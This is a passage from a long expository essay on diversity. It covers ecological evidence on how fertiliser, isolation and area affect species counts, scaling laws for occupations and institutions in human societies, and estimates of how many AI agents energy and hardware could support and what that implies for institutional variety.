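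Much stronger evidence comes from the Nutrient Network, a group of ecologists who run the same experiment in grasslands around the world. They fertilise plots with every combination of nitrogen, phosphorus, and a mix of potassium and other minerals, and leave some plots unfertilised. Stanley Harpole and colleagues reported in 2016 that, across 45 sites, plots given more kinds of nutrient lost more species.

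### Two reasons why fertiliser removes species

Fertilised plants grow taller and denser, so less light reaches the ground. A small herb shaded by tall grass may die however rich the soil is. In 2014 Elizabeth Borer and colleagues tested this at 40 Nutrient Network sites on six continents, using fences to keep large grazing animals out of some plots. Fertiliser reduced diversity by reducing light. Where grazing animals let more light reach the ground, they preserved species that would otherwise have disappeared.

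Fertiliser can also remove species by reducing the number of things that plants compete for. A limiting resource is one whose shortage stops a population from growing. In the simplest models of competition, no more species can live together permanently in a uniform place than there are limiting resources, because the species that can survive on the lowest level of a resource uses it up until its rivals can't maintain their numbers.

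A meadow might have three species. The first copes best with little nitrogen, the second with little phosphorus and the third with little light. All three can persist if each runs short of a different resource. If a farmer adds plenty of nitrogen and phosphorus, only light remains scarce, and the third species displaces the others. The meadow then produces more hay but has only one species.

The two explanations are hard to separate because fertiliser usually produces both effects at once. Harpole and colleagues found that the number of added nutrients predicted the loss of species even after they accounted for the amount of plant growth, which suggests that shade was not the only cause. Ren, Zhao and colleagues added different numbers of resources to a meadow on the Qinghai–Tibet Plateau for six years. They concluded in *Explaining the mechanisms behind niche dimensionality and light-driving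 species diversity* (2024) that both the number of added resources and the lack of light reduced the number of species.

The number of limiting resources cannot explain all the diversity of real meadows, which often have dozens of species but only a few scarce nutrients. *The dimensionality of plant–plant competition* (2026) used plants' effects on one another to estimate the number of niches in each of 12 plant communities, and found far fewer niches than species. In two detailed experiments, changes in the local environment altered which species competed best and so increased the number of niches. A wet year may favour one plant and a dry year another, and both can survive if neither kind of weather lasts long enough to eliminate the weaker competitor.

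Adding some nutrients may even increase diversity. In *Dominant Species Drive Biomass and Diversity Responses to Nutrient Inputs*, Fay and colleagues (2026) found that nitrogen and phosphorus together limited total plant growth in a grassland. A mixture of potassium and other minerals did not limit growth, but it interacted with nitrogen to change which species were dominant, and this in turn affected the number of species. Fay and colleagues think such nutrients could be used to increase diversity if researchers learn to predict when they will help. A change that weakens a dominant plant can make room for others even if total growth does not increase.

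The fertiliser results do not refute the more-individuals hypothesis outright, because fertiliser can double the weight of plants in a meadow while reducing their number if each one grows large enough. In the model above, the energy needed per individual, B, would then rise faster than the energy supply, E, so the number of individuals, J, would fall. The two kinds of evidence also cover very different areas and periods. A fertilised plot loses species to competition within years, while the number of species on a continent depends on how many form and how many die out over millions of years.

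However, the size of the area studied only partly explains how the number of species varies with energy and resources. *Productivity, niche availability, species richness, and extinction risk* (2021) notes that the number of species often peaks at a middle level of plant growth in small areas, but tends to increase with available energy across the globe. Yet *Unimodal productivity–biodiversity relationship along the gradient of multidimensional resources across Chinese grasslands* (2022) found a peak at a middle level across a whole country when it considered several resources together.

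### Isolation and time

A new species usually forms when a barrier, such as a mountain range or a stretch of sea, separates two populations of an existing one, so more energy does not create species by itself. Once separated, each population changes in its own way until the two can no longer interbreed. Even a few migrants can prevent this by mixing the populations' genes. As a rough rule, an island population starts to become distinct when fewer than about one migrant per generation arrives and breeds.

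Isolation can also reduce the number of species. In the theory of island biogeography, which Robert MacArthur and Edward O. Wilson developed in the 1960s, the number of species on an island depends on the balance between arrivals and extinctions. Fewer species reach a remote island, and *A niche‐based theory of island biogeography* (2024) explains that newcomers are also less likely to save a shrinking population there. A remote island may therefore have fewer species than one near the mainland, even if many of its species live nowhere else.

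But as with the ten societies that borrowed one another's institutions, variety within each place can differ from variety across all of them. Remote islands that each have a few species of their own can have more species in total than nearby islands that share the same ones.

The source of new species also affects how strongly diversity responds to area and energy. In the earlier model, existing species gave rise to new ones, and ten times as many individuals supported ten times as many species. Now suppose that new species only arrive from elsewhere, at a fixed rate of I per year. Losses are still S × aS/J per year, so the balance is

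I = aS²/J, or S = √(IJ/a)

Ten times as many individuals now support only about 3.2 times as many species. The increase would be even smaller if many arrivals belonged to species already on the island.

Real data show a similar difference, although the measured exponents do not match this simple model exactly. Matthews, Triantis and Whittaker report that z is generally lowest for patches of habitat on land, higher for islands on continental shelves and highest for remote oceanic islands. They also cite Michael Rosenzweig's argument that z should be close to 1 across whole regions of the world whose species evolved separately. Rosenzweig and Ziv (1999), in *The echo pattern of species diversity*, attribute the pattern among these regions to the formation and worldwide extinction of species, and the pattern among islands to arrivals and local extinctions.

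*A unified model of island biogeography*, a study of birds on 35 groups of islands, supports this account. It found that arrivals matter most on small islands near a mainland, and that the formation of new species becomes more important as islands get larger and more remote.

There may also be a minimum size below which extra space makes little difference to the number of species. Matthews, Triantis and Whittaker describe data on cichlid fish in 46 African lakes. Among lakes smaller than about 1,000 square kilometres, larger ones did not have clearly more species. Above roughly that size, the number rose steeply. Lakes where new species had formed showed a clear increase with area, and above a somewhat higher threshold, those with twice the area had about twice as many species.

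Diversity takes time to adjust to these limits. A new volcanic island starts with no land animals, however much sun and rain it gets, and Kalmar and Currie left such islands out of their data. In the model where species give rise to new ones, suppose each species does so once per million years on average, and the region's energy supply suddenly doubles. The number of species would eventually rise from 100 to 200, but it would take about 2.2 million years to reach 180. The Park Grass plots changed within three years because they only gained or lost species that already existed.

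More resources can therefore raise or lower diversity. If extra rain turned parts of a dry grassland into ponds and woods, plants and animals with different needs could grow there, and the number of species would probably rise. If the same rain only made the grass taller everywhere, more species would have to compete for light, and some would disappear. The effect also depends on whether populations stay apart. A land bridge between two rich islands could leave each with more species but wipe out some that had lived on only one.

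## How has institutional diversity changed as human societies grew?

Plants and animals offer only indirect evidence about institutions, but human groups offer some direct evidence. These groups have ranged from bands of a few dozen people to states of more than a billion, and researchers have counted the occupations, businesses, rules or governments in many of them. Larger groups usually have more kinds of roles and businesses, but the number of kinds grows more slowly than the population. Over thousands of years, most independent societies have also merged into much larger ones.

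Researchers often fit such counts with the formula

D = kN^b

where D is the number of kinds, N is the number of people, k is a constant and b is the scaling exponent. This is the species–area formula with people in place of area. At b = 0.5, ten times the people gives 10^0.5, or about 3.2 times the kinds. Some counts follow a logarithmic curve instead, in which every tenfold increase in population adds the same number of kinds.

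### Occupations and businesses in cities

In *Professional diversity and the productivity of cities* (2012 preprint, published 2014), Bettencourt, Samaniego and Youn counted the occupations in about 400 American metropolitan areas with populations from 50,000 to 20 million. The number of occupations rose steeply with city size among small cities and hardly at all among large ones. Their best-fitting curve gives about 108 occupations for a city with 20,000 jobs, 386 for one with 200,000, and 617 for one with two million.

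The levelling off could simply reflect the limits of the list used to count occupations. The official American list had 811 entries at its most detailed, so no city could be counted as having more than 811 occupations, however many its people really had. If the list has one entry for all cooks, a city's first sushi chef doesn't raise its count.

To test this, Bettencourt and colleagues repeated the count with coarser versions of the list, which combine similar occupations. The curve levelled off each time, at a total set by the length of the list. From the way the curves shifted, they inferred that with an unlimited list the number of occupations would keep growing, with b at about 0.84. Ten times the jobs would then bring 6.9 times the occupations, and twice the jobs would bring 79% more. (The preprint gives about 85% for a doubling, which does not match its own exponent.)

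The number of business types also levels off as cities grow. *Scaling and universality in urban economic diversification* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2016) used records of more than 20 million American workplaces in 366 metropolitan areas. With a more detailed list of business types, the count levelled off only in larger cities, which again suggests that the list caused the levelling off. Before it levelled off, the number of types rose logarithmically with city size, more slowly than the number of occupations in the earlier analysis.

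The number of occupations may also grow logarithmically. Yang, Holehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling laws for function diversity and specialization*, counted occupations in 422 American metropolitan areas and found that each tenfold increase in the working population added about 295 occupations. The analyses are not fully independent, since Hyejin Youn is an author of all three. The disagreement is hard to settle with data from existing cities, because logarithmic growth and a list with too few categories would both bend the curve in the same direction.

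The employment data appear to leave out any occupation with fewer than 30 workers in a city, so a town with 20 opticians would seem to have none. This would exaggerate the difference between small and large cities. Older data conflict with all of these results. According to *Wandering in cities* (2015), Rémi Louf's doctoral thesis, figures that the geographer Brian Berry published in 1967 imply an exponent above 1, so the number of kinds of business would grow faster than population.

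Youn and colleagues' data show separately how many workplaces a city has, how many kinds there are, and how evenly workplaces are spread among the kinds. American cities have about one workplace for every 22 people, whatever their size. A city with ten times as many people therefore has about ten times as many workplaces, but far fewer than ten times as many kinds.

The distribution of workplaces across types of business hardly changes as cities grow. The most common type is the doctor's office in New York and the restaurant in Phoenix, but each city has roughly the same number of workplaces per person in its most common type. The same is true of the second most common type, and so on down the list. Larger cities mostly add rare types.

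These rare types have little effect on the effective number of kinds at order 2. Under Bettencourt and colleagues' approximate formula for occupations, the chance that two random workers share an occupation falls towards 0.028 as a city grows. The effective number therefore approaches 1/0.028, or about 36, even if the count of occupations keeps rising.

An occupation is a role rather than an institution, so these counts are only indirect evidence about rules. Business types are closer to what Hsu and Hannan call organisational forms, but two restaurants of the same type could have very different owners and rules. Evidence from ancient Rome links occupations to institutions more directly. *Division of labor, specialization and diversity in the ancient Roman cities* compared 141 cities and found a correlation of 0.69 between the number of professional associations and the number of occupations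 in surviving inscriptions. However, cities with more surviving inscriptions could easily have higher counts of both.

### Agencies, firms and universities

The number of distinct roles within a single organisation also grows more slowly than the number of people. Yang and colleagues compared organisations of different sizes, counting distinct occupations in companies and government agencies and distinct academic programmes in universities. They also compared single-celled organisms, with proteins in place of workers. The last column of the table is calculated from the exponents.

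| System | Observations | Scaling exponent b | Kinds when size grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian companies | 3,191 | 0.46 | 2.9 times as many |
| US federal agencies | 125 | 0.50 | 3.2 times as many |
| US universities, associate level | 1,069 | 0.52 | 3.3 times as many |
| US universities, bachelor's level and above | 1,328 | 0.57 | 3.7 times as many |
| Bacteria and archaea | 47 | 0.35 | 2.2 times as many |

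Yang and colleagues explain the difference between organisations and cities with a model in which people join one at a time. Each newcomer either takes up an existing occupation or starts a new one. Newcomers are less likely to start a new occupation as the system grows, because someone is more likely to be doing the necessary work already.

In one version of the model, every existing occupation discourages new ones equally, whether it has one member or a thousand. The chance that a newcomer starts an occupation is then c/D for some constant c, so

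dD/dN = c/D, which gives D² = 2cN, apart from a constant set by the starting size

In one version of the model, the number of occupations, D, grows with the square root of the number of people, N (an exponent of b = 0.5), much as in the federal agencies. In the other version, each occupation makes new ones less likely in proportion to its membership. The chance that an additional person starts a new occupation is then c/N, where c is a constant, and D grows with the logarithm of N, as in the cities.

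Yang and colleagues suggest that this happens because an agency's leaders decide centrally which occupations it needs and try to cover them all. Nobody does this for a city, where a large industry may crowd out others. If they are right, a centrally run organisation could keep adding kinds of role at a faster proportional rate than a city. This would matter for the giant AI firms that Imas and colleagues describe, which might contain many specialised roles. But the model shows only that these rules would produce the observed curves, not that managers or city dwellers follow them.

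The model also treats an occupation that is new to one city in the same way as one that is new to the world. When a town gets its first dentist, its count of occupations rises by one, but the world's count does not change. Yang and colleagues think cities probably borrow occupations far more often than they invent them. The model does not include occupations that disappear, such as the switchboard operators who connected telephone calls by hand.

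### Fewer and larger polities

For most of human history, people lived in bands or villages that seem to have been completely independent. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro (1970) wrote in *A Theory of the Origin of the State* that villages began to combine into larger political units in about 5000 BC. The first state followed about a thousand years later, and the process kept accelerating.

Any figure for the number of polities (independent political units) in 5000 BC depends on guesses about the world's population and the size of a typical village, but the fall in their number since then has clearly been large. If today's eight billion people lived in independent villages of 500, there would be 16 million polities. There are only about 190 sovereign states.

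The number of sovereign states has not declined steadily. Gancia, Ponzetto and Ventura (2016), in *Globalization and Political Structure*, report that the number fell from 125 in 1820 to 54 just before the First World War, then rose to more than 190. International trade grew in both periods, from about 2% of world output in 1820 to 8% a century later and more than 20% by 2010, so trade alone does not explain whether states merge or split.

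Gancia and colleagues explain the reversal with a trade-off much like the one in Salop's model. Each country has a fixed cost to run, but public services fit people less well when more people share them. Borders also hamper trade. When transport first became cheaper, states removed borders by growing, sometimes through conquest. Later it became worthwhile to keep the borders and join international unions that made trade across them easier. Small countries could then choose their own schools and welfare systems and still sell their goods abroad.

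Gancia and colleagues acknowledge that factors other than efficiency also shape political geography. Many of the new states emerged from colonial empires, and their people wanted independence for reasons that had little to do with trade. Still, the explanation shows how a larger number of states can coexist with more uniform rules. For example, a state that joins the World Trade Organization adopts many of the same trading rules as the other members.

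The number of states also doesn't reflect how unevenly people are spread among them. India and China each have roughly 17% of the world's population, so the effective number of states at order 2 cannot exceed about 17. Dozens of new small states would barely change the effective number.

### Do large societies resemble one another?

Even a small number of polities could have very different institutions. Peter Turchin and co-authors used Seshat, a database of past societies, to argue in 2018 that societies in different parts of the world had become more complex in similar ways. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of quantitative research on history, includes a study that reduced many social indicators to a single dimension of complexity. If one dimension captures most of the variation among societies, we can infer a lot about a society's other features from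 its position on that dimension.

Miranda and Freeman (2020), in *The two types of society*, used an improved version of the Seshat data to sort 271 past societies into groups. The best fit was two broad types containing five smaller clusters. *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* likewise finds that large groups, cities, political hierarchy and high inequality often developed together, but stresses that at any one time over the past 10,000 years, societies have differed greatly from one another.

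These results concern broad features and hide many differences. Two empires could score the same on a scale of complexity but have different laws on marriage, land and debt. The evidence that societies followed a similar path is therefore stronger for their general structure than for the variety of their institutions.

Even their general structure does not depend only on size. *Scaling human sociopolitical complexity* (Hamilton, Walker et al., 2020) compared 1,121 traditional societies by the number of levels of political authority, from none above the local community to a state with several tiers. On average, each additional level went with a population about 4.5 times as large, so the number of levels rose roughly with the logarithm of population. But the population ranges at different levels overlapped considerably, and some large populations had little hierarchy. The populations were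 those of whole ethnic and language groups, which could contain many independent villages.

### Rules on game servers

Historians have only one past to study, but the internet has produced thousands of small communities that started separately with almost no rules. *Emergence of integrated institutions in a large population of self-governing communities* (Frey and Sumner, 2018) studied communities that play Minecraft on servers run by amateurs. Frey and Sumner contacted about 370,000 servers several times a day for two years and kept 5,216 that had lasted at least a month and fully reported their rules.

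On these servers, most rules are small programs that an administrator installs. One gives players private storage that others cannot steal from, and another records who changed what, so players can trace vandalism. The administrator also limits how many players can be online at once, and Frey and Sumner used this limit as the community's intended size. This limit ranged from 2 to 284, with a median of 6.

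Administrators of larger communities installed more rules. Larger communities also had more types of rule, but they had fewer once Frey and Sumner controlled for the number of rules and the range of problems the rules addressed. They also relied more on rules that increased the administrator's power. These results suggest that large communities have long rulebooks but draw many of the rules from the same few types, although Frey and Sumner think that overlap between their measures may have caused the reversal from more types to fewer.

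They also measured how unusual each community's rules were by counting how many other servers used the same programs. Larger communities had more rules than small ones, but their rules were not clearly more unusual.

Among the larger communities, those with more rules tended to be more successful. Frey and Sumner measured success by the number of players who came back at least once a week for a month. They argue that a large server could hardly keep these players without managing vandalism and scarce computing power. This interpretation is plausible, but the data are correlational. A server might need more rules because it is already popular, or a talented administrator might both attract players and write good rules.

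Players can leave these servers much more easily than people can leave a country. Frey and Sumner think this might explain why strong administrators do well, since they have to govern in a way players accept. The administrators also chose from a shared catalogue of programs, so 5,000 separate founders could draw on the same ready-made rules. Founders who ask the same AI model for advice would also share a source of rules, although a model could write a new one on request.

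### What complexity costs

If larger groups need more rules and offices, they also need more resources to maintain them. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the anthropologist Joseph Tainter argued that societies solve problems by becoming more complex. They add officials, specialists, armies and regulations, which take energy to maintain, at first mostly food and human labour. People tend to start with the solutions that take the least energy and work best, so each later addition brings less benefit for the energy it uses.

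Suppose the people of a valley appoint officials to manage its irrigation, and supporting each one takes ten tonnes of grain a year. The first official settles the worst disputes over water and raises the harvest by 100 tonnes. The fifth raises it by 12, and the sixth by only 8. The people would be better off without the sixth, but they may find it hard to dismiss an official whose work others now depend on.

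In Tainter's account, a society in this position has little left to deal with a drought or an invasion, and many of its people may gain from abandoning the larger structure. His best-known example is the western Roman Empire. Conquest paid for itself while Rome could seize its neighbours' wealth. Once that wealth stopped coming in, the empire had to pay for governing and defending the same territory out of each year's harvest, so emperors raised taxes and put less silver in the coins.

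*The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* notes that many societies shrank because they failed to develop new institutions to control a larger area or adapt to changed conditions. On this view, they had too few suitable institutions rather than too many that were burdensome to maintain. The paper also finds that increases in complexity seem to have been more common than decreases, which would be surprising if the growing burden of complexity usually outweighed its benefits.

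The two explanations are difficult to tell apart because a society that lacked the resources for a new institution and one that never thought of it would leave similar ruins. Tainter's argument also requires returns to keep falling, but some institutions replace several others. A single currency, for example, can make money changers unnecessary. His claim that institutions take resources to maintain is more secure than his account of collapse, because a society always has to support its officials, whether or not their number eventually ruins it.

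### Growth within societies and losses between them

These studies suggest that growth adds specialised kinds of institutions within societies while reducing the number of independent societies. The effect on the total number of kinds worldwide depends on how different the societies were before they merged.

Suppose 100 equally large societies each have 100 institutional forms, and they all merge into one. If the merged society follows the formula with b = 0.5, it has ten times as many forms as each old society, or 1,000. If the old societies all had the same 100 forms, the world gains 900. If no two societies shared a form, the world started with 10,000 and loses 9,000.

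In a case between these extremes, a share u of each society's forms is unique to it, and all 100 societies have the rest in common. The world then starts with 100(1 − u) + 10,000u forms. The merger leaves 1,000, so it reduces the worldwide total if u is above about 9%. With b at 0.84, this threshold rises to about 47%.

Researchers cannot yet say on which side of the threshold real mergers fell. The exponents come from comparing groups of different sizes at about the same time, but testing the pattern would require following the same societies as they grew and recording which institutional forms disappeared. Many villages that lost their independence left no written account of how their people married, inherited land or settled disputes, while the occupations and offices of large states are much better recorded. The evidence is therefore more likely to miss losses than gains, and the missed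 losses may include the loss of variety between cultures that worries the economist Robin Hanson.

### From people to AI agents

Putting the number of future AI agents into D = kN^b would not reliably predict how many kinds of institution they would have. Even for people, the result depends heavily on which curve is correct. Suppose a city with a million jobs and about 570 occupations grew to a billion jobs. Bettencourt and colleagues' exponent implies that it would have about 330 times as many occupations, while Yang and colleagues' logarithmic curve implies only about 2.5 times as many. Both curves come from American cities, all of which are far smaller than that.

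AI agents may also lack the human limits that produce these curves. A person who spends ten years learning surgery cannot spend the same years learning tax law, so a city needs different people for the two jobs. Every copy of one AI model might be able to do both, so adding copies could increase N without creating new roles.

Bettencourt and colleagues' own explanation of their exponent shows how much could change. They assume that each person needs access to a fixed number of occupations, A, through m personal contacts. With D occupations among N people, there are D/N occupations per person, so the contacts provide access to mD/N. Setting this equal to A gives

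D = AN/m

They estimate that people in larger cities have more contacts, with the number per person, m, growing roughly as N^(1/6). The number of occupations, D, then grows as N^(5/6), and 5/6 is about 0.83, close to the measured 0.84. But software agents might be able to contact every other agent on a network. Then m would grow in proportion to N, and the number of occupations would stop growing unless each agent also needed access to more of them.

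It is unclear how to count agents. A company could start a thousand copies of a model for a ten-minute task and then shut them down, and a census might count them as a thousand agents, one or none. If agents mostly act for people, it may be better to keep N as the number of people. Cheap agents would then affect k, the constant that sets how many kinds a population of a given size has. Comparing large cities with small ones cannot show how k would change, because their inhabitants had much the same technology.

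## How many agents could energy and materials support, and what follows for diversity?

Every running AI agent needs electricity and computing hardware, so only a limited number can run at once. A simple budget gives a rough estimate:

number of running agents = power available × share used for running agents ÷ power per agent

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of about 55 gigawatts (GW). All of that power could run about 55 million agents at 1 kilowatt each, or 550 million at 100 watts each. The IEA expects data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of about 108 GW, which could run roughly twice as many agents.

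These figures for power per agent are only illustrations, and data centres also do a great deal besides running agents.

### Power per agent

The best evidence on power comes from AgentPerf, a test by Artificial Analysis. According to Nvidia, it replays recorded sessions of AI agents writing software and counts how many agents a system can serve at once without becoming too slow. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 61,400 agents per megawatt for Nvidia's GB300 chips, or about 16 watts per agent. Nvidia's older H200 chips served 2,600 per megawatt, or about 385 watts per agent. Slower agents need less power. Forkast reports 91,507 agents per megawatt, or about 11 watts per agent, when each agent had to produce only 20 tokens (words or parts of words) a second.

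These figures are probably too low for a real data centre. They work out to only 0.94 kilowatts per GB300 chip, which may leave out some of the power for cooling and other equipment. The test also used DeepSeek V4 Pro, which takes less energy to run than the most capable models.

We can adjust for the model using *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* by Li and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI. They estimated how much hardware manufacturers could build with the memory shipped from 2025 to 2027. That hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives a range of 33 to 171 million for frontier models, so a frontier agent needs roughly 11 to 58 times as much hardware. If power rises in proportion, it needs between 180 and 940 watts, so the illustrative values of 100 watts and 1 kilowatt were reasonably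 close.

The share of power that runs agents is harder to estimate. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, the world's AI chips needed a little over 10 GW in January 2026. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI used about 44% of its computing to run models, and the rest for training and experiments. If that is typical, about 4.4 GW was available for running models. The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to use three times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025, which would raise this to about 13 GW.

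| Model and hardware | Power per agent | If all data-centre power in 2025 ran agents | With 4.4 GW, 2025 | With 13 GW, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper model, GB300 chips | 16 W | 3.4 billion | 270 million | 810 million |
| Cheaper model, H200 chips | 385 W | 144 million | 11 million | 34 million |
| Frontier model, low estimate | 180 W | 310 million | 24 million | 73 million |
| Frontier model, high estimate | 940 W | 59 million | 5 million | 14 million |

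Even the smaller numbers for 2025 are too high, because people also use that computing for ordinary chatbot conversations, and many of the chips were older than the GB300.

The column for 2030 assumes that power per agent stays the same, which it almost certainly won't. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, but also that tasks for agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimated that the "AI population" could grow about 25-fold a year, with 2.5 times as much computing for running models and a tenfold gain in efficiency each year. Four years of tenfold gains would multiply every number in the last column by 10,000. But the tenfold rate is for a fixed level of ability, and people tend to use much of the gain to run better models.

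### Running copies and distinct agents

Li and Bye count each continuously running session as an agent. This is reasonable for estimating how much work the hardware could do, but less so for estimating how many parties might need institutions, because 1,000 copies with the same goal and owner would have little need for a court.

Distinct agents can also outnumber running copies, because agents can take turns on the same hardware. If the fishmongers' arbitrator works for one hour a week, a session that runs day and night could serve 168 such schemes, each with its own rules and records. At one hour a week each, the 14 million sessions in the last row of the table could support about 2.4 billion agents.

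Estimates of the number of AI agents depend heavily on how they are counted, as Epoch AI's 2025 estimate shows. OpenAI's GPT-5 was producing about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinks through the equivalent of about 240,000 tokens in a working day, so by this measure GPT-5 equaled about 80 million workers. But on software tasks, GPT-5 used far more tokens than that to do a person's daily work, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Comparing OpenAI's computing power with that of human brains gives about 100,000. Epoch AI combined the two token methods into an estimate of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. None of these methods measures how many separate goals or owners the agents have.

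### Chips, memory and grid connections

An agent needs power, chips and memory, so whichever of these runs short first limits the number of agents.

Memory matters especially for agents because they keep long records of their work and constantly reread them. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* describes data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. In August 2026, agents there used 7.3 trillion tokens and humans used 1.4 trillion, but more than 85% of the agents' tokens were stored text they were rereading. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, to last until at least the end of 2027. The memory maker Micron expects shortages of memory and storage to get worse in 2027 and 2028.

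Power stations and grid connections take a long time to build. Some American developers are planning gas-fired generators beside their data centres to avoid waiting for the grid, though satellite images suggest that only about a fifth of these projects have begun clearing land or building. The IEA calculates that such a site needs generating capacity 30% to 70% above its demand to be reliable. Gas turbines are also scarce. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports Epoch AI's projection that the largest AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 9 GW, about as much as nine nuclear reactors produce.

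Patel argues in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that the United States will be able to supply enough power, and that by 2030 the tightest constraint will be ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips.

A rough calculation suggests that a shortage of power could still keep some of the hardware from being used. At 57.5 agents per GB300 chip, the rate in the AgentPerf test, Li and Bye's 1.9 billion agents would need about 33 million chips. Even at 0.94 kilowatts each, these chips would use 31 GW. Manufacturers could have enough memory for them by the end of 2027, but 31 GW is about what all AI chips would use in 2030 if their present 10 GW tripled. Li and Bye also warn that construction could delay the use of this hardware.

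Scarce materials also tend to be concentrated among a few companies and places. Epoch AI found that four chip designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, took more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of its capacity for one essential kind of chip packaging in 2025. PYMNTS reports that Epoch AI's study of supercomputers found 75% of their computing power in the United States and 15% in China. The effective number of host countries at order 2 was therefore about 1.7, no matter how other countries shared the remaining 10%. According to the IEA, nearly half of US data-centre capacity is in five regional clusters.

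More agents would not raise that effective number if they ran in the same places. A single American law on what agents may do would affect most of them, whether there were ten million or ten billion. If such a law allowed agents to work only for registered companies, it could remove more kinds of institution than the extra agents had made possible.

Still, the owner of a data centre does not necessarily set the rules of the institutions its agents serve. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing in 2025. Others used the rest, though there were not necessarily many of them.

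### Many small agents or a few large ones

With a fixed amount of power, people can run many small agents or fewer large ones. Suppose that n agents, each using power w, together produce n^u × w^v units of work. The exponent u shows how well the work divides among agents, and v shows how much an agent gains from extra power. If total power is P, then n = P/w, and the output is

P^u × w^(v − u)

When v is greater than u, output rises with w, so a few large agents produce more than many small ones. The reverse is true when u is greater.

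Agents can easily divide the work of settling disputes about late fish, because each case is separate and two agents can hear twice as many as one. Designing a new legal system is harder to divide because somebody has to make the parts fit together. In a report that Epoch AI summarises, Phil Trammell argues that even with millions of virtual researchers, progress may depend on how well their work can be divided, coordinated and recombined. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that a given amount of computing will often achieve more with fewer, smarter systems. The same computing could also give each system more time to think instead of running more systems.

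The choice between small and frontier models could matter more to institutions than growth in the electricity supply. With one full-time agent per institution, 13 GW in 2030 would support 810 million institutions using the lower-power model, but only 14 million using frontier models, on the high estimate of their power use. The larger number is an advantage only if small agents are good enough. People may not trust a small agent to decide who keeps a house after a divorce, but it could manage a tool library. Large agents might also be better at adapting one set of rules to each user, which would reduce the demand for separate institutions.

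### Founding new institutions and maintaining old ones

Agents that hear an existing institution's cases and keep its records cannot spend the same time founding a new one.

Suppose agents supply W years of work annually. Founding an institution takes f years of work, and maintaining it takes m years of work annually. If there are K institutions and a share d of them close each year, people have to found dK new ones annually to keep the number steady. Together, founding and maintenance use all the available work when

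dKf + Km = W, so K = W/(m + df)

The table uses invented figures, with a million agent-years of work annually and 10% of institutions closing each year.

| | Work to found one | Work to maintain one for a year | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.5 years | 0.1 years | 6.7 million |
| Founding takes half the work | 0.25 years | 0.1 years | 8 million |
| Maintenance takes half the work | 0.5 years | 0.05 years | 10 million |

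If institutions never closed, the limit would be W/m, and the resources needed to found them would affect only how quickly society reached it. At that limit, new kinds could appear only if old ones closed or the budget grew. As in Tainter's account, existing institutions would use up the resources new ones need, but collapse would not have to follow.

For now the budget is growing too fast for this to matter much. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports growth of about 3.3 times a year since 2022, so maintaining everything that used the whole of last year's capacity would take only about 30% of this year's. Capacity for running agents grew even faster, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, because new chips are especially good at running them. But a Russian article on Li's finding, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год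 в 4,6 раза* (2026), adds that Epoch AI expects growth to slow, and that GB300 chips achieved only about half the throughput the estimate assumed when tested. Epoch AI notes that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so building computing capacity even faster would require dramatic economic changes.

When growth slows, people may have to choose between keeping a little-used old institution and starting an untried new one. They could close the old one, keep its written rules, which can be stored without running any agents, and restart it later if they wanted. But they would lose whatever its members knew and never wrote down.

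### Energy and distance beyond Earth

The sun gives out about a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth, as Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* points out, and almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system. If power per agent stayed the same, the sun's whole output would support about a billion times as many agents as all the sunlight on Earth. Even if the number of kinds grew only with the square root of the population, as it roughly does in federal agencies, there would be about 32,000 times as many kinds. This estimate is very uncertain because it extrapolates far beyond the data, which come from 125 agencies.

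More energy could also reduce diversity. Forethought warns that one country or company might turn a temporary lead in technology into permanent superiority, without attacking anyone, by claiming unclaimed resources in the solar system. If it controlled all of the sun's output except the sunlight that reaches Earth, which everyone else shared, it would have about 99.9999999% of the energy.

Beyond the solar system, distance would make such control harder. Light takes about 4.2 years to reach the nearest star after the sun, and about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. A settlement at the nearest star would wait at least 8.4 years for an answer from Earth. A parliament with members in both places could not debate a bill with such delays, and a prisoner in the settlement might finish her sentence before a court of appeal on Earth replied. AI agents that worked ten times as fast as people would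 do the equivalent of 84 years' work during that wait.

Suppose each rule in a society has a 0.1% chance of changing in any year. A settlement around the nearest star would change less than 1% of its rules in the time it took to send a question to Earth and receive an answer. A settlement 1,000 light years away would wait 2,000 years for an answer and change about 86% of its rules in that time. Distant settlements could therefore develop very different institutions, much as populations on separate islands become different species.

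Distance delays borrowing between settlements but doesn't prevent it, because a radio message can carry a complete legal code or even a copy of an AI model. Settlements that began with copies of the same model might also make similar changes independently.

The rules could also be fixed before anyone leaves. Arguments about lock-in suggest that every ship could carry the same constitution and loyal AI systems to enforce it. Settlements might then remain alike for millions of years without communicating. Distance would help keep them alike, because a settlement that discovered a mistake could not persuade the others for a very long time. Even a right for any group to leave and found its own settlement would have to be in the rules from the start.

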